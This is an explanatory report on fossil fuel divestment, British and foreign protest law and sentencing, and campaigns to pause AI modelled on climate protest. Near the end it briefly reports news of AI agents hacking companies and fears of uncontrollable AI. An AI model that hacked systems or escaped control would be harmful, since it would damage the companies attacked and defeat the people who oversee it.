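BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, has faced pressure from both opponents and supporters of climate action. Texas once blacklisted it for its climate policies. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how it won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. In August 2026 the Dutch pension fund Recreatie withdrew nearly half a billion euros from BlackRock over the company's fossil fuel investments, according to Common Dreams' *Dutch Pension Fund Pulls Nearly Half a Billion Euros From Climate 'Megapolluter'* (2026).

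Banks have retreated as well. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance around the start of 2025, and the alliance closed that October. Its members had promised to bring their lending into line with net zero by 2050. Ameli told DW that such voluntary commitments had achieved little so far, so the retreat may have affected lending less than the headlines implied. In the studies that Green and Vallee review, banks with broad climate commitments cut their lending to polluters no more than other banks did, while banks with specific coal policies cut theirs a lot. A bank can leave an alliance and keep its coal policy, so campaigners have more to fear from changes to coal policies than from banks leaving alliances.

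Strict policies are rare outside coal. The World Benchmarking Alliance assessed 400 large financial institutions in 2026. Only two, the Dutch bank ING and the Swiss bank Zürcher Kantonalbank, had promised both to phase out existing fossil fuel exposure and to stop new financing, according to Argus' *Institutions lack fossil finance phaseout plans* (2026).

Harvard's is the most prominent divestment pledge now in dispute. In 2021 the university said it would let its remaining fossil fuel investments wind down. It published no climate report in 2025, and its 2026 update replaced the figure for the endowment's fossil fuel share with what its managers call a "forward-looking analysis". The Harvard Crimson calculated from tax returns that Harvard owns about 60% of an energy fund with shares in Sable Offshore, an oil company. Hernandez, Mancini and Santelli (2026), in *Harvard Committed To Fossil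 Fuel Divestment. Has It Kept Its Promise?*, write that the university has "effectively gone back on its word". They lead the student group that grew out of Harvard's original divestment campaign.

That accusation is hard to prove. Private funds often tie up money for a decade, so an institution could keep a promise to let old investments expire and still own some of them five years later. But without the percentages, outsiders can't tell whether the holdings are shrinking. Stand.earth's website still lists Harvard among the notable commitments.

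New pledges come largely from small institutions. During the UN climate conference in November 2026, 33 religious and related organisations, including five Catholic dioceses and 16 religious orders, announced that they had divested, according to ICN's *As COP31 meets, new wave of faith institutions divest from fossil fuels*. One of them, the English region of the Daughters of Mary and Joseph, had already divested in 2020. The amounts are unlikely to affect an oil company much, but announcing the pledges together during the summit makes sense if the aim is to influence public opinion.

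### Staying invested and voting

Shareholders who sell also give up their votes, usually to someone who cares less about the climate. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore recommend buying shares in polluting companies instead, and using the votes to change how the companies behave.

Voting has one clear advantage over selling: investors can concentrate their votes in a few companies. In Berk and van Binsbergen's example, ethical investors own 2% of the market. They could use that money to buy just over half the shares in companies that make up nearly 4% of the market, or about a seventh of the dirty sector, and control them. If they sold instead, they would raise the sector's cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points. But no pension trustee would put a fund's entire savings into a few coal and oil companies, so in practice shareholders have to persuade others to vote with them.

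Shareholder campaigns for change at oil companies have occasionally succeeded. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, got three directors elected to the company's board by arguing that it was unprepared for a move away from oil. BlackRock and other large asset managers backed the fund. But ExxonMobil did not turn away from oil, and in 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. A Texas law that restricts state business with financial firms that boycott energy companies has since given asset managers a reason to be careful about supporting such campaigns.

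The Church of England long kept its oil shares and pressed companies to change, but it abandoned that approach and joined the divestment pledges in 2023. A campaigner quoted in Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Surpasses 1600+ Commitments* calls shareholder engagement "a now proven futile strategy". That claim is too sweeping, and Stand.earth has an interest in making it, but the Church's decision is harder to dismiss because it had tried engagement for years.

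Engagement can also fail to reduce total emissions, because a company under pressure from shareholders can improve its own figures by selling its dirtiest assets. Green and Vallee cite research by Duchin and colleagues, who found that pollution from such assets didn't change under their new owners.

Some campaigners have turned to banks instead. In June 2026 Cambridge University began moving money to financial institutions with a greater focus on sustainability, according to Varsity's *University begins divestment from banks financing fossil fuels*. Cambridge's deposits matter little to a large bank, but the evidence for a financial effect is strongest for lending. A bank that wants the university's business back can also adopt a stricter policy on financing fossil fuels.

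## How states have responded: new laws, policing and prison sentences

Governments have passed laws against protesters who block roads, and several American states have passed laws against financial firms that took part in divestment. Between 2022 and 2026, the British Parliament passed three Acts restricting protest, while judges gave longer sentences and ruled out defences that activists had once used.

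### The Acts of 2022 and 2023

The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 put the judge-made offence of public nuisance into statute. Under section 78, in force since 28 June 2022, a person commits a crime if they intentionally or recklessly obstruct the public in exercising a right that everyone shares, such as driving along a highway, unless they have a reasonable excuse. The obstruction doesn't have to be serious. The Act also made blocking a highway punishable by prison and let police restrict protests for being too noisy.

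The new offence was formally milder than the old one, which had no maximum sentence and didn't require intention or recklessness. Section 78 sets a maximum of ten years. But judges took that maximum as Parliament's view of how serious nonviolent protest could be, as the Court of Appeal explains in *R v Hallam and Others* (2025), and therefore as a reason to pass stiffer sentences than before.

The Public Order Act 2023 went after particular tactics.

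| Offence | Act | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance, including obstructing the public | 2022 | 10 years |
| Causing serious disruption by tunnelling | 2023 | 3 years |
| Interfering with key national infrastructure, such as major roads and oil facilities | 2023 | 1 year |
| Locking on (attaching oneself to a person, object or building to cause serious disruption) | 2023 | 6 months |

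Lawyers who represent protesters said in *Written evidence submitted by the Network for Police Monitoring Lawyers Group* that they could think of hardly any protest activity, however peaceful, that carried no risk of arrest and prosecution.

The Supreme Court has since narrowed section 78. In July 2026 it acquitted six Animal Rising activists who had blocked the entrance to a dairy for four hours (Camp, 2026, *The Weekly Round Up*). The only road to the site was private, and staff and lorry drivers used it with the owner's permission, not by public right, so the activists hadn't obstructed a right that everyone shares. Section 78 still covers blocking a motorway, but it may not cover a blockade at the end of an oil company's private road, although prosecutors could try another charge, such as aggravated trespass. The ruling therefore favours protest against companies over protest against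 motorists, and surveys show that the public does too.

### Injunctions, contempt and remand

A company or public body can also ask the High Court for an injunction, an order that forbids named people, or anyone at all, from blocking a particular road or terminal. Breaking the order is contempt of court, which a judge sitting without a jury can punish with up to two years in prison, often within weeks. In November 2021, before either of the new Acts was in force, nine Insulate Britain members went to prison for contempt for three to six months.

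Researchers at Queen Mary University of London and the campaign group Defend Our Juries have compiled the fullest count of jailed protesters. They documented 286 cases since 2019, covering both climate and Palestine protesters (Montague, 2026, *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists*). In the 256 cases where they could verify the time in custody, it totalled 136 years, an average of 28 weeks per case. One in five people spent more than a year in prison. Contempt of court accounted for 40% of the cases and conspiracy for 17%.

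Montague reports that in 60% of cases, the time people spent on remand (in custody before trial or sentence) exceeded the sentence they eventually received. Tim Crosland of Defend Our Juries calls this "punishment without trial". Montague, whose article is based on the group's press release, doesn't specify whether the 60% refers to every case or only to people held on remand.

The figures are also weaker evidence about climate activists than they seem. Of the Palestine protesters, 60% spent more than six months on remand, while only one in three of the whole sample spent that long in any kind of custody, so the share among climate activists must have been lower still. Real Media reports that the research took almost a year because there were no central records. The count may well have missed people, and there is no comparable figure for the years before 2019.

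Courts can refuse bail to people who seem likely to reoffend, and they had reason to do so with some activists. All five organisers of the M25 gantry protests, for example, were already on bail in other cases. Arrests still rarely lead to prison. Ní Chearnaigh (2026), in *Climate protest and conscientious motivation after R v Hallam*, cites a count by the campaign group Global Witness of around 7,000 arrests of climate activists in the UK since 2019.

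### What defendants may tell a jury

Juries used to hear a good deal about the climate. In 2008 one acquitted six Greenpeace activists of criminal damage at Kingsnorth, a coal power station, after expert evidence on the urgency of climate change. In 2021 another cleared activists who had damaged Shell's London headquarters, though the judge had rejected their main legal defence. Ní Chearnaigh sets out how higher courts have since shut most of these routes:

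- Consent. A person who damages property has a defence if they believed the owner would have agreed had they known of the damage "and its circumstances". Activists argued that the circumstances included the climate crisis. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that they must relate directly to the damage itself, so evidence about climate change is inadmissible on this point.
- Protecting other property. An Extinction Rebellion member spray-painted a council's offices to press it to act on the climate. The High Court ruled in 2021 that putting pressure on an authority doesn't give property the immediate protection that this defence requires.
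- Human rights. For aggravated trespass and interference with national infrastructure, courts treat the definition of the offence as having already balanced protest against other people's rights. The jury doesn't weigh them again.

The judges said they were interpreting statutes in the ordinary way and had made no special rule for protest. It is hard to see how they could let jurors excuse damage because the cause is urgent without offering the same excuse to campaigners against abortion or immigration. But defendants who admit the act and can't give their reasons have very little else to tell the jury.

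In October 2023, two students sprayed orange paint on Oxford's Radcliffe Camera, which cost the university just under £3,000 to remove. Just Stop Oil (2026) reports that the judge ruled out their defences before the trial and indicated that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty. Noah Crane pleaded guilty. Daniel Knorr went to trial and represented himself. He told the jurors that another jury had acquitted students who did more costly damage at King's College London. The judge told the jurors that this was "a court of law not a court of sympathy", and the jury convicted him. In September 2026, Knorr was sentenced to 20 weeks in prison and Crane to 16, both suspended for two years, with unpaid work and costs.

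Two months later another jury acquitted the five Extinction Rebellion activists accused over the windows of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters. The five had waited more than four years for the verdict. One of them told Extinction Rebellion UK that the prosecution had no evidence of a conspiracy. Jurors don't give reasons, so it is unclear whether they sympathised with the activists or found the case unproved.

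### The M25 five

Roger Hallam, Daniel Shaw, Louise Lancaster, Lucia Whittaker de Abreu and Cressida Gethin organised the M25 gantry protests of November 2022. A few days before the protests, they spoke to potential recruits on a Zoom call. Hallam said that climbers spaced evenly around the motorway could bring the whole network to a halt, and that he wanted "such massive economic disruption that the Government cannot ignore the demand".

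Liberty's *The ‘chilling effect’ on climate protest as temperatures soar across the UK* says the activists went to prison "after discussing an M25 protest on Zoom". This omits that Lancaster rented a safe house for the climbers and bought their equipment, and that police caught Whittaker de Abreu and Gethin dressed and equipped to climb.

Police arrested 45 people on or near the gantries over four days. The protest delayed 708,523 vehicles by a total of 50,856 hours, at an estimated economic cost of £769,966, and the Metropolitan Police alone spent more than £1 million. The average delay was just over four minutes per vehicle, but some delays were much longer, and some people missed funerals.

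A jury convicted all five of conspiracy to cause a public nuisance on 11 July 2024. A week later Judge Hehir sentenced them for the gridlock they had intended as well as the delays they had caused. All had earlier protest convictions and knew that an injunction covered the motorway. Hehir hoped that "exemplary sentences" would deter them and others.

In March 2025 the Court of Appeal cut all five sentences. It ruled that Hehir had taken no account of the activists' conscientious motives or their rights to free expression and assembly when he sentenced them. Landmark Chambers' *Court reduces manifestly excessive sentences for Just Stop Oil M25 conspirators* lists the new terms.

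| | July 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam | 5 years | 4 years |
| Shaw | 4 years | 3 years |
| Lancaster | 4 years | 3 years |
| Whittaker de Abreu | 4 years | 2½ years |
| Gethin | 4 years | 2½ years |

Whittaker de Abreu hadn't disrupted the trial or offended again, and Gethin had been only 20 at the time of the protest.

Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace intervened on the activists' side when the court heard 16 Just Stop Oil appeals together. The outcome was a limited victory for the activists, as the court left ten sentences unchanged, including sentences of two years and of 20 months for throwing soup at *Sunflowers*. It also endorsed the main reason for severity, which is that persuading people differs from compelling them. Most marches hold up traffic as a side effect, whereas Hallam had made disruption the purpose. In October 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further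 appeal because it saw no arguable point of law, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *R v Hallam and others (Appellants)*.

Both sides in this argument cite a 2006 passage in which the senior judge Lord Hoffmann described an understanding between protesters and the courts. Protesters act with a sense of proportion and accept their punishment, and courts in return take their motives into account. The Court of Appeal holds that people who set out to gridlock southern England haven't kept their side of this understanding. Critics answer that courts fail to keep theirs when they impose prison sentences of several years. Ní Chearnaigh points out that whenever the European Court of Human Rights has accepted the prosecution of a nonviolent protester as proportionate, the detention was suspended or lasted only a few days. That court has not yet ruled on the British sentences.

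### Protest as terrorism

Prison sentences imposed in June 2026 could matter more to climate saboteurs than the M25 case. Four members of Palestine Action, a direct-action group, had broken into an Israeli-owned arms factory near Bristol and caused £1.2 million of damage. One of them hit a police officer with a sledgehammer and fractured her spine. ABC News' *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory* (2026) reports that the judge found a "terrorist connection" and imposed sentences of four years and eight months to seven years and eight months. Each must serve at least two-thirds of their sentence.

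Prosecutors hadn't charged any of the defendants with a terrorism offence. The judge relied on the damage being serious and meant to influence the government, intimidate people and advance a cause. As Ní Chearnaigh observes, this reverses the law on motive. A political motive may reduce a climate activist's sentence under the M25 ruling, but it is part of the definition of terrorism.

Sitting in a road probably falls outside that definition because it isn't violent and doesn't cause serious damage, but smashing dozens of petrol pumps might fall within it. No British government has yet banned a climate group as a terrorist organisation, though the government did ban Palestine Action, a pro-Palestinian group, in 2025. The Court of Appeal upheld that ban in June 2026, and the group has permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Human Rights Watch's *New UK Prime Minister Should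 End the Assault on Protest Rights* (2026).

### "Cumulative disruption"

The latest law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, affects groups that protest repeatedly, as Hallam's plan for mass arrest required. Section 165 requires senior police officers to consider the combined effect of repeated protests in an area. If the series as a whole may seriously disrupt the life of the community, they can impose conditions on a march that would do little harm by itself.

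Hodge Jones & Allen's *Understanding Your Protest Rights Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that section 165 of the Act, which took effect on 29 June 2026, reverses a 2019 High Court ruling that separate gatherings couldn't count as one. Police had wanted this change for years. The ruling came after they used their existing powers against every gathering in Extinction Rebellion's October protests in London that year. Ministers tried to make the change through regulations in 2023, but the court quashed the regulations the following year.

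The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), argues that several lawful protests can together wear down a neighbourhood even if none is disruptive enough for the police to step in. It says there will be no blanket limit on how often people may protest, and that any conditions must be necessary and proportionate. Opponents call this approach rationing, because one group's right to march may depend on what unrelated groups did the month before.

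Hodge Jones & Allen, the solicitors who represented the M25 five on appeal, say that officers can now prohibit a march entirely, whereas the factsheet refers only to conditions. But a condition that moves a march miles from its target could come close to a ban, and judges will have to settle questions like this. The law firm DWF, in its briefing for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, rates legal challenges to the new protest powers as highly likely.

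There are hints that judges may be receptive to the police. The Jewish Chronicle reported that in September 2026 a judge found a police ban on anti-Zionist protests in Swiss Cottage, north London, was not unlawful, because the protests and counter-protests were causing confrontation and arrests (*Police ban on antizionist protests in Swiss Cottage was not unlawful*, 2026).

Human Rights Watch's *New UK Law Includes Stifling New Protest Measures* (2026) questions whether the police needed the power. Tens of thousands of people joined two rival marches in London on Saturday 16 May, before the power was in force, and both were largely peaceful. But one peaceful day is weak evidence about a neighbourhood that has a protest every week. Liberty makes the stronger complaint that Parliament passed the Act before the government had published the independent review of protest law it had commissioned.

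### Other countries

German courts have mostly been more lenient. Sprengholz and Meier (2024), in *Radical Climate Movements*, mention prison sentences of six months for spraying a university building and eight months for repeated road blocks. A Berlin court ruled that the authorities couldn't bill activists for the cost of road blocks. But police have detained some Last Generation members to prevent road blocks, and in Bavaria a judge can extend such custody to two months.

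The greater threat to Last Generation is a law against criminal organisations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Police raided members' homes in May 2023. Prosecutors in Brandenburg charged five people under this law in May 2024, and prosecutors in Munich charged five more in March 2025. Like the conspiracy charge in Britain, it can be used against organisers who took no direct part in the protests. It may also deter donors, because supporting a criminal organisation is also a crime.

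Italy's new laws target specific protest tactics. A January 2024 law introduced fines of up to €60,000 for damaging monuments and artworks, on top of any criminal penalty. In 2025 the government made it a crime to block a road with one's body, punishable by up to two years in prison when done as a group.

In France and Australia, courts undid some of the harshest measures. The French government dissolved Les Soulèvements de la Terre, an environmental network, in June 2023. France's highest administrative court reversed the decision that November, agreeing that the network had encouraged damage to property but finding dissolution disproportionate. In 2022, New South Wales introduced sentences of up to two years for blocking major roads. A magistrate there gave Deanna Coco 15 months for stopping one lane of traffic on the Sydney Harbour Bridge, but an appeal judge replaced the prison term with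 a conditional release order. Another court struck down part of the law in 2023.

The United States has imposed both the longest prison sentence and the largest damages award. Jessica Reznicek received eight years in 2021 for sabotaging the Dakota Access pipeline, after the judge applied a terrorism provision much as the British judge did in 2026. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay the pipeline's owner, Energy Transfer, more than $660 million over the protests of 2016 and 2017. The judge later cut this to about $345 million. The company had accused Greenpeace of defamation and of helping protesters trespass and cause damage. Greenpeace says it played a minor part in a campaign led by Native Americans.

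The verdict against Greenpeace, one of the movement's more moderate groups, shows that the legal consequences of a disruptive protest can fall on people who didn't carry it out. The verdict came from a private lawsuit, so a government that wanted to protect protest would have to do more than restrain its police.

### Did disruption bring on the crackdown?

The UK government began tightening protest law before Just Stop Oil existed. It introduced the bill that became the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 in March 2021, almost a year before the group formed and six months before Insulate Britain first blocked the M25. Ministers proposed the locking-on offences that November, during the Insulate Britain protests. The House of Lords rejected them in January 2022, but Parliament passed them in the Public Order Act 2023.

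These dates suggest that earlier disruption was a cause. The Court of Appeal has said that Parliament created section 78 against a background of growing protest by Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain. The judges also wrote that the need for deterrence in sentencing had grown because groups like Just Stop Oil were staging more disruptive protests. Just Stop Oil therefore probably pushed sentences up, even though it came too late to cause the first law.

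Berglund and colleagues describe the group as "possibly" or "somewhat" counterproductive in this respect, but object to blaming people for their own repression. According to Liberty, about 90% of the protests that police have restricted since 2022 were environmental, though a police monitoring group has criticised the data. The government's factsheet on the 2026 Act, however, justifies the Act's restrictions near places of worship by citing the protests over Gaza since October 2023, and doesn't mention the climate.

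Ministers had public support from the beginning. In February 2022, when few people had heard of Just Stop Oil, YouGov found 63% in favour of proposals to criminalise tactics such as road blocks and slow marches. Only 16% thought the policing of protest was too strict. But when Berglund and colleagues had YouGov ask in 2023 what punishment would suit a "non-violent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road", the answers were much milder.

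| Most appropriate punishment | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| None, or a minor one | 39% |
| A large fine, community service or similar | 25% |
| Prison | 29% |

The researchers conclude that there was little support for criminalising protest, but their question doesn't quite support that. Someone can want road blocking to be a crime and still think a fine is enough, so the two polls are compatible. The second poll does show that most people hadn't called for prison sentences.

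Respondents were less forgiving when asked about particular offenders. In 2024, when YouGov asked about the Just Stop Oil activists who had just received long sentences, a majority thought the activists deserved jail. The difference may be due to the group's name or to the scale of the M25 protest, since "blocking a road" could also mean a ten-minute protest outside a town hall.

### Does repression win sympathy?

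According to Hallam's theory of mass arrest, a crackdown would bring the public over to the protesters' side. Sprengholz and Meier tested a similar idea in November 2023 with 1,132 Germans. All of them read a description of Last Generation. Half then read that politicians had condemned the group and a court had jailed a member for eight months. The other half read that politicians had shown understanding and courts had ruled in the group's favour. Both versions used real statements and rulings. Participants then decided how much of a €100 raffle prize they would give to the group if they won.

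Contrary to the researchers' expectations, reading about the strict response didn't raise donations among the 39% who thought that German climate policy didn't go far enough. Donations in this group were slightly lower, though chance could explain the difference. Among the 36% who thought that climate policy went too far, reading about the strict response reduced donations a little.

Most participants did not see the state's response as harsh. Even among those who wanted more climate policy, fewer than half of those who read the strict version rated the response as strict, and only 24% of the whole group approved of the protests. Participants of every opinion thought the strict response was more appropriate than the lenient one.

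A minority did behave as Hallam would have hoped. Among people who considered the response very strict, donations were about €5 higher for each step towards "inappropriate" on a seven-point scale. This is weak support for his theory, because people who already liked Last Generation would be more likely both to call its treatment unfair and to give it money.

Repression harsher than an eight-month prison sentence, such as five years for planning a protest or police beating people who don't resist, might provoke a stronger reaction. But in the Berlin experiment by Joly and colleagues, a driver's use of force against a protester didn't increase sympathy for the protester either. Both results suggest that repression helps a movement only if the public already thinks well of it, and the public usually doesn't think well of groups that block roads.

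### Does prison deter?

Liberty and Global Witness believe that the new laws have frightened people away from climate protest. If they are right, the laws are deterring people, as the judges intended, but they may be deterring lawful protesters too. The timing partly supports this view, since Just Stop Oil stopped in the spring after the M25 sentences, but the group was also short of money and could claim a victory. Extinction Rebellion cited the criminalisation of protest as one reason for giving up mass disruption at the start of 2023, but that was months before a court sentenced Morgan Trowland to three years in prison for closing a bridge on the M25, the first of the very long sentences.

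Short sentences clearly failed to stop the most committed protesters. The defendants' own barrister told the Court of Appeal that they had expected to spend some time in prison. The judges took this as proof that a short term was not enough, but it doesn't show that a long one works better. Another judge, Lord Leggatt, had earlier suggested that conscientious protesters generally need less punishment than other offenders to deter them from reoffending.

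Research on other movements is mixed on whether repression reduces protest. Sprengholz and Meier cite studies in which coercion increased protest in West and East Germany, and one in which it weakened the Black Panthers in Baltimore. One explanation is that repression reduces protest at first but increases it later, as anger builds up.

It is too early to know how Britain's new laws have affected disruptive protest. About 60 people took part when Just Stop Oil returned to block the road outside Parliament in September 2026. In the spring of 2022, before section 78 was in force, police had arrested around 400 people.

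## Climate protest as a model for campaigns to pause AI

Some former climate protesters now campaign against advanced AI. They fear that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will build systems nobody can control, and they want governments to halt the work, at least temporarily. Their protests began in 2023 and are still small, so they have little experience of their own to show whether disruption would help.

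### Three groups and their tactics

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It is a network of local groups that wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it mostly holds small protests outside company offices. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law.

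Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had met through PauseAI, founded a more radical group, Stop AI, in 2024. PauseAI says they left because its leaders wouldn't let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and on anything more capable. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut.

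ControlAI, also founded in 2023, lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

### From a padlocked door to a jail term

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. They refused, so officers cut the chain and detained several of them. The offices were closed because it was a Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, so the blockade can't have kept many people from work.

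That September, Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's offices and took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. He had left Stop AI in August after internal disputes. Farahn Morgan (2026) reports on the website UnHerd that the hunger strike got press coverage but no response from the company. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. A brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and he said the way to pressure a company was "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

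In November 2025, Stop AI said Kirchner had assaulted another member and talked of giving up nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November. KQED reports that the authorities believed Kirchner had made threats, but Stop AI said in a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that it knew of no specific threat. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Kirchner had disappeared and was still missing three months later.

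On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama, with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member of either.

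The padlocked door led to a trial in 2026. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, admitted blocking OpenAI's entrance and hoped to use the trial to publicise the danger of AI. The jury found her guilty on all four counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one count, interfering with a business, over free speech concerns, and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) says she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already been held in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI, so it is safer to call Kaufmyn the first person known to have served a sentence for such a protest.

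Protests became more frequent that summer. In July, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*). Thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Later that week, demonstrators dressed as rogue AI agents took balloons into the company's lobby in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". The stunt drew national attention, according to Bishop (2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*).

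Protests to pause AI are still small by the standards of climate protest. On 20 October activists in 50 American cities and college campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development, but only about two dozen gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). Torrez (2026) reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that a rally in the city a month earlier was about the same size. According to Mills, PauseAI described its 21 November rally, which drew around 1,000 people, as its largest yet, but Extinction Rebellion's "Big One" was about 100 times larger.

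On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders.

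### What activists took from the climate movement

The clearest links between the two movements are personal. In April 2022 Reichstadter held a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County. Kaufmyn told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring Stop AI, which was trying to build a healthier internal culture after Kirchner's disappearance. Stop AI's website also repeats the theory behind mass arrest, which is that nonviolent movements can win quickly once enough people cooperate.

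In Britain, Roger Hallam announced the online launch of Pull the Plug in early 2026. The group's website calls for regulation and democratic oversight of AI, a much milder demand than a pause. The group planned to follow its London march on 5 December with a discussion of the results of a citizens' assembly on AI, an idea also found in Extinction Rebellion's third demand. Mills names Extinction Rebellion as a joint organiser of the march, but *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) credits only Pull the Plug.

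Irreplaceable, the American nonprofit behind the October walkout, launched in August 2026. Its founders include several climate activists, along with civil rights and union leaders. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders and Campus Climate Network among its partners, as well as Public Citizen, one of the groups that sued the following month.

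Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who started out in environmental policy, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that oil companies had lied about the effects of fossil fuels, and that campaigners shouldn't let the AI industry "set the narrative" either.

Other activists look for models outside the climate movement. Trazzi cites Gandhi, and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, cites the British campaign against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, twenty years after the main abolitionist committee was founded. Kaufmyn believes there is a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. If she is right, a campaign that moved at the pace of abolition or the climate movement would be too slow.

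### Whether AI safety should become a mass movement

People who work on AI safety, the effort to stop advanced AI from causing disasters, have mostly worked within institutions, by taking jobs at AI companies, advising governments and writing for think tanks. They helped bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act.

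Supporters of a mass movement think such gains need public pressure. They also point to the industry's money. Leading the Future, a network of political campaign funds that backs pro-AI candidates, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Social Change Lab argued in a 2025 report that social movements may suit the issue of AI because the technology is developing quickly and unpredictably. In 2023, the writer Erik Hoel summed up what works for climate activists as "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

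The climate record only partly supports using climate protest as a model for campaigns to pause AI. School strikes probably won votes for the German Greens and helped them into government, but the party was out of office again by 2025, so popular movements can also lose what they have gained.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He expects simplistic messages to dominate it and unworkable proposals to confuse the policy debate. He also fears the movement would link serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, expects that passionate people who misunderstand the problem would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. His example is the dispute over how much water data centres use.

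Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that specialists underestimate what the public can understand. She has more sympathy for the worry that AI will become a partisan issue. De Simone shares that worry, saying that American climate politics became polarised and that campaigners must avoid this "at all costs".

Rogers thinks a radical wing can help a movement by making its issue more prominent, or harm it if the wing's members turn to violence. As an example of the benefit, she says Insulate Britain's unpopular road blocks helped moderate groups win real policy changes. The road blocks' effect on policy is not well documented, though the attention they drew is.

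The climate experiments offer some reassurance against Leicht's fear, since none found that radicals lowered average support for a separate moderate group. But they surveyed members of the public, and Leicht also worries about how officials and companies see AI safety organisations. Public surveys wouldn't detect a minister losing trust in an adviser, for example.

AI protesters also risk alienating the many natural allies who work for the companies they target, a problem climate protesters mostly didn't have. Blockading OpenAI might upset a safety researcher who privately wants development to slow down, whereas blockading an oil terminal was unlikely to upset anyone at Friends of the Earth. Stop AI hasn't tried hard to keep such people on its side. In February 2025 one of its protesters got on stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement supplies much of the money for AI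 safety, and called the speaker a murderer.

### Does the public already agree?

Climate protesters started with most of the public already worried about their issue, which may have protected the cause from their own unpopularity.

The public is wary of AI, but its views on a pause are probably less firm. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's most recent survey as of late 2025, 72% of Britons said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. But people who want AI regulated don't necessarily want its development stopped. In American polls from 2023, more than half of respondents supported pausing some kinds of AI development and around 45% thought AI could cause human extinction, yet fewer than 0.5% called AI the most important political issue. Those polls are old for a subject that changes so quickly.

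Low salience gives protesters more room to gain, because the most reliable effect of disruptive climate protest has been to raise salience. Low salience also makes backfire more likely. If a government campaigned against an AI pause, support for the pause could prove as easy to erode as British support for a ban on new oil and gas licences.

In an experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory, people who saw media coverage of extinction risk from AI became more supportive of a pause. The coverage was about the danger, not protesters, so the result doesn't show whether news of a blockade would have the same effect.

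The largest known surge in support for PauseAI UK came from events it didn't organise. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026. There had been many news reports of AI agents hacking companies, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Only Miller and one other person had attended the group's first protest, in 2023. Three years of small protests may have given people somewhere to go once the news had worried them.

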